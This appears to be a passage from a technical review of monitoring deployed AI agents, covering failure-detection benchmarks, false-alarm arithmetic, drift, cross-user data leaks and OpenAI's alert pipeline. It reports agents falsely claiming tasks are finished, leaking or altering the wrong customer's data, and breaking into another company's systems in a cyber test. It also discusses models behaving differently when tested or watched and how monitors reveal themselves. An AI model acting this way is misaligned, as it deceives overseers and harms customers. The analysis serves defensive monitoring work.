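The labels are still useful for deciding what to monitor. Malformed tool calls and unreachable tools were the critical failure in only 9 of the 170 runs. Misreading a tool's output was much more common, at 20% to 34% depending on the source. A monitor that checked only for such technical errors would have missed most of these failures.

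### Planted errors

Because labelling is slow, researchers increasingly plant errors in successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, the 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs made this way, from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted one controlled error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know that the inserted error caused the failure, which is hard to establish when a run fails naturally.

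Even so, some of these runs have several acceptable answers, according to *DeFA* (2026), which tests an attribution method on 300 of them.

The larger problem is that a planted error can be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro and AFTraj, a dataset that mixes planted and natural errors. On each, a predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. On AFTraj, a classifier that read one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. The two tied overall, but a different mix of errors would have put one of them ahead.

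Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with errors they planted themselves. In one set, they changed which earlier step a later step depended on. A trivial check for signs of the edit found every altered step, so they published the results only as diagnostics.

Planted errors are useful for testing whether a detector can recognise a specific fault, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would detect an agent's own mistakes.

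### Deciding whether a finished run failed

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely entirely on planted errors. They started with 31,742 good runs across 13 kinds of task, including maths, coding and web navigation, and altered a step in each. A language model then wrote a plausible continuation from the altered step. Together with the originals, this gave 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Human reviewers checked 500 and agreed with the automatic label for the type of error in 96% of cases and for its position in 94.5%.

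They then trained a small language model, TrajAD, to detect faulty runs and locate the error. On test runs, it had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, where recall is the share of faulty runs it flagged. The best untrained model of similar size had a recall of about 70%, so training on a particular kind of fault clearly helps a detector find more of it. The difference was much larger for locating the error. TrajAD identified the step and described the error acceptably in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for any untrained model.

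About a third of the planted faults were wasted steps in runs that still completed the task, such as cleaning the same object twice. A shop might want to know about those, but probably wouldn't stop a refund over one. Liu and colleagues describe TrajAD as a runtime monitor that would check at regular intervals and return the agent to the step before the error. Their detection scores are for whole runs, and they report no measure of delay.

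"Real-time" in the title of Trajectory Guard refers to the detector's speed. The detector takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the language-model judges it was compared with took at least 557 milliseconds. That speed is useful for a blocking check, but a fast check can still detect a failure long after it occurs. Advani tested the detector on complete sequences, so the test did not measure this delay.

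The detector was trained on 5,752 good sequences of steps. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three bad steps into other good sequences, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a phone-contract task. On 1,000 good sequences and 836 altered ones, the detector had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%. It did worse on long sequences, probably because 128 numbers are too few to summarise all the steps.

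Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside datasets. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs in a security benchmark and 92% of the 184 runs in Who&When. Two of the judges flagged all 184 Who&When runs. Neither test included healthy runs, so a detector could have scored 100% by flagging every run.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a separate study by the same author, examines natural failures called false successes, in which the agent wrongly reports the task as finished, as in the shop's false refund email. The main dataset has 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a simulation that checks the final state of a database. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani used patterns in the closing messages to label 616 of the failures as false successes, and people agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample. False successes made up 45%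 of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That checking may explain the lower rate, but one such domain isn't enough to establish that it does.

The study then used five different prompts to ask five language models whether runs had succeeded. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random failed run a higher suspicion score than a random successful one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing at random to 1 for a perfect detector. The best judge reached 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. All five predate 2026, so stronger current models may do better.

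A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The comparison with the judges is somewhat unequal, because only the classifier learned from labelled failures.

The practical comparison in the study is less reliable. The study reports that when each method flags its most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of runs were false successes in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The classifier still looks better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of failures, but its practical advantage is smaller than reported.

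Advani repeated the analysis on 1,879 failed runs by coding agents on AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps, where a classifier reached 0.95. Because every run had failed, the classifier was separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. That is an easier problem, since whoever runs the agent can read the admission.

SILENT-Bench is a harder test with no planted errors. Naagarajan and Streif ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, as a service agent for simulated airline and retail customers. The main detection dataset has 660 runs, labeled according to the final state of the database, and only 64 of them succeeded.

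| Detector on SILENT-Bench | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Unfamiliar tool transitions | 0.619 |
| Difference of text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

The activation-based detector is the best of these, but counting steps comes close. The study's main statistical comparison is with transcript length, a weaker baseline than step count. On the airline runs alone, the activation-based detector scores 0.783 and step count scores 0.769, so most of its advantage comes from the retail runs.

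The judge erred in the opposite direction from the judges in the false-success study, calling 99% of runs failures, including nearly all the successes. Naagarajan and Streif argue that a transcript often doesn't show whether the run succeeded, because a successful run can end in the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. Giving the judge access to the database would probably help, but that is a different and more expensive check.

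In the runs where no tool returned an error (73 failures and 62 successes), the activation-based score fell to 0.624, with a plausible range of 0.52 to 0.72. That is better than chance but far too weak to use for deciding whether to stop a payment.

### Raising an alarm on an unfinished run

Several of the best signals in these experiments are unavailable while the agent is working: the length of the run, the closing message, and which step is the last. Some of the signal may be available earlier. In the false-success study, a classifier that ignored the closing message did almost as well as one that used it, though it still had all the other steps.

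Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on partial traces, using 376 coding runs from the SWE-Gym collection and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They averaged the AUROC for early warning over four lengths of partial trace.

| Runs | Best detector, early warning | Best detector, finished run |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-Gym) | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Customer service (tau-bench) | 0.645 | 0.665 |

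Detectors seem to do almost as well when they see less of the run, but this result is probably too optimistic. The lengths tested go up to the finished trace, so the average may include some complete runs. The lengths also appear to be percentages of each run. If so, a detector could infer from the size of the first quarter that a run will be long. A live monitor couldn't do this, because it doesn't know when a quarter of the run has passed. Size matters a lot in the coding runs. On finished coding runs, features describing how steps depend on each other raised a simple size-based detector's score by 0.147, but they added nothing once the researchers allowed for size more flexibly.

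The customer-service test is closer to the shop's problem, and detectors did poorly on it even with the full trace. In a stricter test, detectors had to catch a planted fault as it happened while flagging no more than 5% of fault-free cases. The best detector caught 12% of the 82 faults. This figure is only a rough indication because the planted faults showed signs of editing, though those signs should have made them easier to detect.

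CatchBench lists time to detection among its measures, but it ranks early-warning detectors by AUROC, which doesn't account for delay. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* counts the steps left after a failure begins, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

The table compares the main experiments on the conditions that matter for live use.

| Experiment | Runs | Share that failed | Unfinished runs tested | Detection delay |
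|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | All | No | No |
| TRAIL | 148 | Most have several errors | No | No |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | All | No | No |
| AgentRx | 170 | All | No | No |
| TrajAD | 63,484 | 50% | No | No |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,822 in test | 83% | No | No |
| False success, tau2-bench | 9,876 | 18% | No | No |
| SILENT-Bench, detection | 660 | 90% | No | No |
| CatchBench, coding runs | 376 | About half | Yes | Listed as a measure |

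Judges in Who&When could read a run step by step, but they already knew it had failed, so the study didn't test whether they could detect a failure early.

### Precision when one run in a thousand fails

Failures are more common in all of these experiments than they might be in a well-run live service. Precision depends on how common failures are, as the previous section explained, so the published figures for it are almost useless to a deployer. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better to live use.

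Naagarajan and Streif publish both for a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors. On 165 runs, it caught 57.6% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its precision was 98.8%, mainly because 144 of the runs had failed. If the shop handles 100,000 runs a day and 0.1% fail, the same detector would catch about 58 of the 100 failures and flag 4,995 healthy runs:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.576\times 0.001}{0.576\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 1.1\%$$

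There would be about 87 false alerts for each real one. Naagarajan and Streif make the same calculation for higher failure rates and find that 38% of alerts would be real if 5% of runs fail, and 10% if 1% fail. They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for people to review.

The 1.1% is uncertain because the test included only 21 successful runs. The published figures imply that the detector flagged one of them, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. Trajectory Guard's test had more healthy examples, and its published figures also imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If 0.1% of runs failed, its precision would fall from 94% to just under 2%.

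The combined detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.06% for half of its alerts to be real. A researcher would need roughly 5,000 healthy runs with no false alarms to be confident that the rate is that low. Tau2-bench is the only natural-failure dataset in the table with that many successful runs.

### From known failures to new ones

Even a very large test set wouldn't establish how well a detector catches failures that are missing from the set. A few experiments approximate this situation by testing detectors under conditions that differ from those in training, with mixed results.

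TrajAD transferred fairly well to new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a version without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. It detected faults almost as well as the full version, but located only 38% of them, compared with 53% for the full version. The kinds of planted fault were the same in training and testing, so the experiment tested transfer to new tasks more than to new failures.

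The false-success classifier did worse. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69 or lower. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome brought it back to at least 0.79. A company could collect those examples for a common failure, but not for one it has never seen. In a small test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the classifier's verdict in 20% to 25% of cases.

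In SILENT-Bench, a language model plays the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model, the AUROC of a text-based detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation-based detector rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The text-based detector had apparently depended on how the simulated customer wrote, and a real shop's customers don't write like either model.

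Controlled tests are good for comparing detectors on known failures, especially when the tests include simple baselines and naturally occurring errors. They can keep a deployer from buying an elaborate monitor that does no better than counting the agent's steps. However, a deployer can't use them to predict how many new failures a monitor will catch in live traffic, and has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own healthy runs.

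## What testing before release misses in live systems with many users

Live runs differ from test runs in ways that a larger test set doesn't fix. Suppose the shop starts selling its refund agent to other shops. Before release, the shop's staff write 500 complaints, decide the right refund for each, and run the agent on a copy of one order database. After release, a hundred client shops use the agent at once, each with its own refund policy, order system and staff permissions.

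| | Test before release | Live service with many users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written in advance | Whatever people ask that day |
| Correct answers | Known for every task | Usually unknown during the run |
| Users | One tester with one set of permissions | Many people with different aims, permissions and data |
| System | One fixed version of the model, tools and data | Any of these can change overnight |
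| Mistakes | Staff reset the database | Money leaves the account |

Ordinary software testing relies on assumptions that suit the middle column. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, list five that agents strain: that a repeated test gives the same result, that evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole, that developers can state the requirements explicitly, that test conditions can stand in for real ones, and that a system correct at release stays correct. Research on these problems is uneven. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 concern whether a result stays valid over time. (One person screened the papers, and the counts measure attention, not quality.)

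### What practitioners told NIST

The main evidence from people who monitor AI systems for a living comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, report on three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and sorted everything into six categories of monitoring:

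- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service run consistently?
- Human factors: are its outputs clear and useful to people?
- Security: can people attack or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and internal rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what does it do to people and society more widely?

A refund on the wrong order belongs mainly under functionality. Practitioners seemed less worried about what to measure in this category than about how to measure it. Across all categories, they complained that they had no trusted standards for methods or tools. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or what their organisation planned to do once a monitor found an anomaly. Measures also differ so much between uses that one attendee's organisation couldn't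 easily build a shared monitoring platform. In the shop example, one client may count a refund without a returned item as a failure, while another routinely gives such refunds to save postage.

These quotations are good evidence that practitioners in several kinds of organisation have run into these problems. They don't show how many organisations have them, how much harm results, or which remedy works. The hosts asked about gaps, barriers and concerns, so a long list of problems was likely. The quotations come from notes of unrecorded sessions, and the speakers are anonymous, so a reader can't check whether a complaint came from a company with many agents or none. The workshops also covered AI systems in general and took place over a year ago, before many current agent tools existed.

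### Live runs have no answer key

Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge an output. In the shop's test, staff know which order each invented customer means, but in a live run only the customer knows, and the monitor can't check every refund with her. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth as a barrier, and quote earlier work describing labels for live outcomes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable."

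A shop's customer may not report a wrong refund until a week later, when she reads her bank statement. If the agent refunded the wrong one of two orders that cost the same, nobody may ever notice. Staff could label runs sooner, but at five minutes each, 200 runs would take almost 17 hours. Customer feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because people mostly ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, as one workshop attendee pointed out.

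Without ground truth, it is also hard to set a baseline (the normal rate of failure) or a threshold (the deviation that should trigger action). The shop could use a substitute, such as the share of customers who write again within a week, but that share can change for other reasons, including slow post. If 3% of refunds had gone to the wrong order since launch, a baseline built from the first month would treat that rate as normal, and a monitor trained on runs assumed to be healthy would learn to treat those failures as healthy.

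A test's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, a customer-service simulation, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, some agents looked overconfident partly because the test marked their correct answers as wrong. Unlike in a live system, researchers can inspect and repair a fixed set of 50 tasks.

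### What an average success rate hides

If a shop's agent passes 95% of its tests, the shop can't tell from that figure whether the agent always fails on the same 5% of tasks or occasionally fails on any of them.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference in their February 2026 study, which they have since revised to cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. For *T* tasks, their score for consistent outcomes is:

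$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

Here *p̂*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeeded. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds on three of five attempts at every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The shop could use the first agent safely by sending the tasks it fails to a clerk, but with the second it wouldn't know which tasks to send.

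Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The researchers also reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, although most performed well when tools failed or returned data in a new format. This matters for a service with many users because thousands of customers will word their complaints differently from the 500 that the shop's staff wrote.

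Predictability concerns how useful an agent's stated confidence is. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has improved in recent models. But an agent that reports 80% on every task, and succeeds on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated and gives a reviewer no help in choosing which runs to check. To help the reviewer, its confidence has to be higher on successes than on failures. Agents generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Because the agents gave their confidence after finishing, the scores don't show whether a monitor could have used it to stop a payment.

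The study has only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, and language models judged the safety violations. Its finding that incorrect charges or refunds were the most common kind of violation is still relevant to the shop.

### A system that keeps changing

Drift is change after release that makes earlier test results less representative. The shop's agent could drift because a supplier ships a faulty batch of kettles, the model provider releases an update, or a client changes its refund policy. An agent that stores notes from earlier runs can change even if nobody updates anything.

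Without labels, a monitor can still compare this week's inputs and actions with last month's. If the share of runs that end in a refund rises from 30% to 45%, something has changed, but the cause may be faulty kettles, in which case the agent is doing its job. Conversely, the agent might start choosing the wrong order for customers who have two, without changing the number or size of refunds. The shop can therefore use drift in the data to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the agent is failing.

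Some changes may matter less than deployers fear. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models handled reordered fields, new date formats and renamed tool details, but live systems also change in other ways.

Intervening also changes the data used to measure drift. One workshop attendee asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects that measurement. For example, if a shop's monitor blocks most refunds above $200, the completed runs will contain few large mistakes. The shop could conclude that the agent has improved and remove the monitor that was preventing those mistakes.

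NIST AI 800-4 leaves open how often to check. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and others asked whether time or events should trigger a new evaluation. The shop can use different schedules for different checks. Each payment needs its own check, but the shop can compare refund rates once a day. The shop knows when the model, a tool or the instructions change, so it makes sense to repeat the original test each time.

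An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite findings that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. The shop's test might contain obvious cues, such as 500 orders placed on the same day. If the agent is more careful when it sees those cues, the test will overestimate how well it does with real customers.

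Watching live runs avoids that problem, since real customers don't give the agent signs that it is being tested. But the agent may respond to signs of the monitor instead. Some of the literature Rao and colleagues review warns that a model could appear cooperative while monitored and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely. This part of their report contains warnings and questions, but no estimate of how often deployed agents do this. A developer can hide a monitor that runs in parallel by keeping any sign of it out of what the agent reads. A check that blocks actions is harder to hide, because the agent learns that its action didn't go ahead, and often why.

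### One client's failures among 10,000 runs

Even if the shop knew the outcome of every run, the overall success rate could hide a serious failure. Suppose the service handles 100 runs a day for each of 100 clients, and 95% of each client's runs succeed. If one client then changes its order-number format and its success rate falls to 45%, the overall rate falls only to 94.5%.

The client has 1% of the traffic, so a fall of 50 percentage points for that client lowers the overall rate by 0.5 points, to 94.5%. To judge whether that is unusual, the shop can compare it with the standard error, which measures how much a rate varies by chance. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent runs, it is:

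$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| | Runs per day | Fall in success rate | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.22 points | 2.3 |
| Affected client | 100 | 50 points | 2.2 points | 23 |

A fall of 2.3 standard errors happens by chance on about one day in 90. A careful operator might notice it but wouldn't know which client to call. The affected client's own rate shows the problem clearly.

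The shop could check every client separately, but this brings back the false-alarm problem. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks give about five false alarms a day. A healthy client has about five failed runs a day, so the shop could set the alarm to require at least 14. It would then get about one false alarm every three weeks across all 100 clients. The affected client reaches 14 failures after about 25 runs, or six hours if its runs are spread evenly over the day. This is a good way to find a broken integration, but the alarm comes too late to help the 14 people whose runs failed.

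Small clients are harder to protect. If the same 10,000 runs came from 2,000 clients with five runs each, an alarm set at three failures per client would produce about two false alarms a day. If a client's success rate fell to 45%, the alarm would catch the drop on only 59% of days.

All of these figures assume that runs are independent, and runs by one user usually aren't. One member of staff may submit the same badly formatted file 40 times, which gives 40 failures with one cause. If *ρ* is the correlation between two runs by the same client on the same day, and each client has *m* runs, the standard error grows by a factor of:

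$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 runs per client, a correlation of even 0.05 between runs from the same client makes the standard error of the overall rate 2.4 times larger. The fall in the overall rate is then less than one standard error, too small to distinguish from normal daily variation, but the client's own fall is still more than nine standard errors. Correlation therefore strengthens the case for checking clients separately, but the thresholds have to be based on how much each client's results normally vary.

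The example also depends on someone knowing which runs failed. If staff label a random 2% of runs, they see about two a day from the affected client. They could instead label a few runs from every client, but they would then know less about the largest ones.

### Checks within a run, across runs and on structure

Comparing a client's results with its usual ones can reveal failures that are hard to see in any single run. In a June 2026 workshop paper, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues, most of them staff of the company Reins AI, compared such checks with checks on individual runs. They tested both kinds on a system that audits company documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. All the documents were synthetic. The system made 120 runs on clean sets of documents and 100 on sets with one planted error, such as a total that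 didn't add up.

The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. It reported no errors in any document.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings:

| Scope of check | Findings | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | Mostly details that didn't fit the document, because the system read it as an invoice |
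| Across runs | 97 | Runs with unusually incomplete data or unusual timing |
| Structure | 220 | In every run, fewer documents processed than the system expected |

The checks within a run found the same defect about 46 times per run, with almost no variation. The checks across runs found something in 41% of runs. One of these checks compared how much data the system had extracted in a run with the average of all the other runs, so that an extreme run wouldn't skew the average it was compared with.

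None of this distinguished the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that defects in how a system's parts fit together can mask errors in individual tasks, so a deployer should fix those defects before relying on error detection. That is plausible when a defect affects every document in the same way. They expect a defect that appears only on, say, long documents to hide only some errors.

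The rest of the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. The structural finding was an artefact of the simulator, which had counted hidden macOS files and so expected 20 documents when there were only 10, none of which was missing. The results count the timing check as one of two "across runs" checks, but the paper's own list has it as a within-run check. The paper also reports that 24% of the findings across runs were critical, but these are exactly the 23 findings from the check that was labelled "critical" in advance, so the study doesn't show that those runs were more harmful.

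The experiment used no live data either. A developer could have found the invoice defect before release by giving the system a purchase order and looking at what it extracted. They could also have found the comparison defect by checking which documents reached the part that compares them. The study is better evidence for the value of checking how a system's parts work together, at any stage, than for the claim that only live monitoring can find certain defects.

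### Data that leaks between users

A service with many users can also give one user's data to another, a failure that a single-user test can't reproduce. Many agents have a memory: software saves notes from earlier runs and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and saves one scientist's crystallography methods in a shared knowledge base. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise her unpublished work.

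The leak happens in ordinary operation. The agent saves whatever seems useful, the software retrieves whatever seems relevant, and the model uses what it receives, with no step requiring a check on who owns the note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study called MemLeak that traced leaks to this kind of pooled retrieval. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model is a poor safeguard because developers train most language models on conversations with one user at a time and don't train them to track who may see what.

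A test with a single user can't reveal whether an agent leaks one user's data to another, because the tester owns all the data. In live use, the leaked information is accurate and comes from a real tool result, so a monitor that looks for invented facts will pass it. The person whose data leaked isn't in the conversation and may never find out.

Like memory, a cache can pass one user's data to another. This can happen if the cache, which stores recent results for reuse, doesn't label them by user. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists this problem along with routing errors and poor separation of sessions.

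An agent can also change the wrong person's data. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail task in which a lookup matched two customers. When the wrong customer came first, agents changed her account and leaked her data. Adding the customer's street to the lookup and checking it on the server prevented both errors as long as the user told the truth. Someone who knew another customer's street could still pass this check, so a real shop would also need to verify identity.

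The more dependable remedy is for the software that stores the data to return only what the current user may read. This rule has to apply to every way of requesting data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that had suitable rules and correctly identified each agent. But when an agent asked for a record by its number, the service checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same organisation, so an agent with low privileges could read another group's record. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 repeat attempts to do this failed.

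Testers can find such gaps before release if they set up more than one user. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a test with three invented departments and 300 requests in which a user from one department asks for another's documents. The main measure is the share of requests that return any unauthorised text. To run a similar test, the shop would create two fake clients with distinctive data and ask for each one's data from the other's account.

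Some sharing between users is useful. For example, an agent that has learned how a supplier's returns form works could use that knowledge for every client. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes storing such experience separately from personal preferences, with consent and safeguards in real use. Someone still has to decide whether a note about a supplier is general experience or describes one client's confidential arrangement.

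### Detailed monitoring against privacy

Data can also leak from the monitor. To check whether a refund was right, the monitor needs the customer's complaint and her orders, which may include her address and an embarrassing purchase. Removing her name may not hide her identity. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify the user.

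One approach is to analyse many conversations together and report only the patterns, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models. Clio's developers say that more detailed findings protect privacy less, and that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended. They also warn that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, which have different users and abilities.

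The earlier example shows roughly how much aggregation limits monitoring. Suppose the shop's monitoring team is allowed to see success rates only for groups of *g* clients, each with 100 runs. The affected client's fall lowers the group's rate by about 23/√*g* standard errors. In a group of 20, that is about 5, so the team can still tell that something is wrong. But it can't tell which client needs help or look at a failed run to find the cause.

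Aggregated analysis also can't stop an individual payment, because it reveals a pattern only after many runs. To stop a payment, an automated check has to read the full trace. The check can run inside the client's own systems and send out only an alert, and some monitoring tools are designed to work this way. A person who investigates the alert will probably still need to open the trace. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of healthy runs, staff will read about 95 customer conversations a day in which nothing went wrong, so a lower false-alarm rate protects privacy and saves time.

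### What offline evaluation does better

Live monitoring can't replace offline evaluation, because much of the evidence in this section depended on controlling the task. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running the same task five times, which the shop can't do with a real customer's refund. In offline tests, the shop can also compare two versions of the agent on identical tasks, make a payment service time out on purpose, or check whether the agent would delete a database, without harming anyone. It can use invented customers for all of these tests, which avoids most of the privacy problem.

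Findings from live use can then improve the tests, which Rao and colleagues describe as one purpose of monitoring. Suppose a clerk discovers that the agent refunds the wrong order when a customer writes "the second one". The shop can rebuild the case with invented names, record the correct answer, and add versions with different wordings and clients. It should first run the old version of the agent on the case to confirm that the test reproduces the failure.

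One pass after the fix isn't enough to show that it worked, because agents are inconsistent. An agent that still fails one time in five would pass five attempts in a row 33% of the time. The shop would need 14 straight passes to bring that chance below 5%. It can then keep the test case and run it again after every change to the model or tools.

A test set built this way contains only the failures somebody noticed. If the monitor misses silent failures, the tests will miss them too, and both will appear to improve. To find those failures, the shop needs people to label a random sample of runs that raised no alert, including ones the agent reported as successful.

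## How monitoring works in operation

OpenAI has published several accounts of how it monitors its own agents. They are detailed enough to follow an alert from the first automated check to the people who can stop the agent, but they describe the system's design and targets more fully than its results.

### The path of an alert

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that the company expanded after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into another company's systems. Suppose an agent at OpenAI is fixing a bug, finds a password in a file, and starts using it to reach a database it has no permission to read.

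Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass cases that look concerning to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case is escalated. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning text and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

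OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags an agent's activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, an engineer who can't make sense of a trace can pause the run without first proving that something is wrong. The rule suits internal training and testing, where a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and computing power. A mistaken pause would do more harm at the online shop, because customers would be waiting for their refunds.

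Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first flag, which is 1,200 steps at three seconds per step. That hour doesn't include the time between the start of the failure and the first flag. These targets may be short enough to interrupt a long break-in, but making a payment or deleting a file still needs a blocking check.

A monitor can't catch failures in runs it doesn't read. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its frontier training runs, so some other runs with tools went unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it applied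 similar monitoring to customers' agents, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Records in different hands

OpenAI can monitor its internal agents this closely because it developed the model and runs the agents. The online shop rents its model and uses another company's payment service, so no single company has the full record of a refund.

| Record | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|
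| The customer's complaint and her orders | The shop |
| The model's activations | The model provider |
| The full reasoning text | The model provider, which may pass on a summary |
| The tool call and its reply | The shop |
| The payments that actually went out | The payment company |

In the earlier example, a refund call times out and the agent pays the customer twice. The shop's trace contains one time-out and one confirmation. The payment company's log contains both payments, but not the complaint that explains why only one was due. To detect the failure, someone has to combine the two records before the second payment becomes permanent.

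The shop may not reliably receive the reasoning text either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its release and found that the customer interface didn't consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The card also reports AISI's warning that such gaps could undermine monitoring based on the summaries if they persist in live use.

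Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for traces, which would record the model called, the tools used and the data accessed, so that one monitor could work across many systems. For example, if one of the shop's clients records a refund as 40 dollars and another as 4,000 cents, a rule that compares refunds with prices will give wrong results. The format would also need a common run number, so that the shop could match an entry in the payment company's log to the agent's call.

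Even with a common format, no one has to share their records. The payment company may have good reasons to refuse, including the privacy limits described earlier. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it.

They also argue that logging everything is too expensive. In their example, a bank's agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They say the cost of keeping and processing records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical.

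Processing the text from agent runs probably costs more than storing it. Suppose a service handles 100,000 runs a day with 50 steps each, and each step adds 20 kilobytes of text. The total is 100 gigabytes a day, which a business of that size can afford to store. But this is also about 25 billion tokens, and processing them with a language model at $1 per million tokens would cost $25,000 a day.

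Operators can reduce costs by monitoring only a sample of runs. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security teams did this when traffic grew, for instance by logging one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring trends but poorly for catching rare failures. If 100 of 100,000 daily runs fail and the monitor reads one run in 1,000, it will read a failing run about once every ten days.

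They therefore also recommend monitoring agents according to risk, so an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings. They say these decisions are currently based more on engineering budgets than on risk. The same approach works within a single agent. For example, the shop could read every refund call closely and only a sample of the order lookups.

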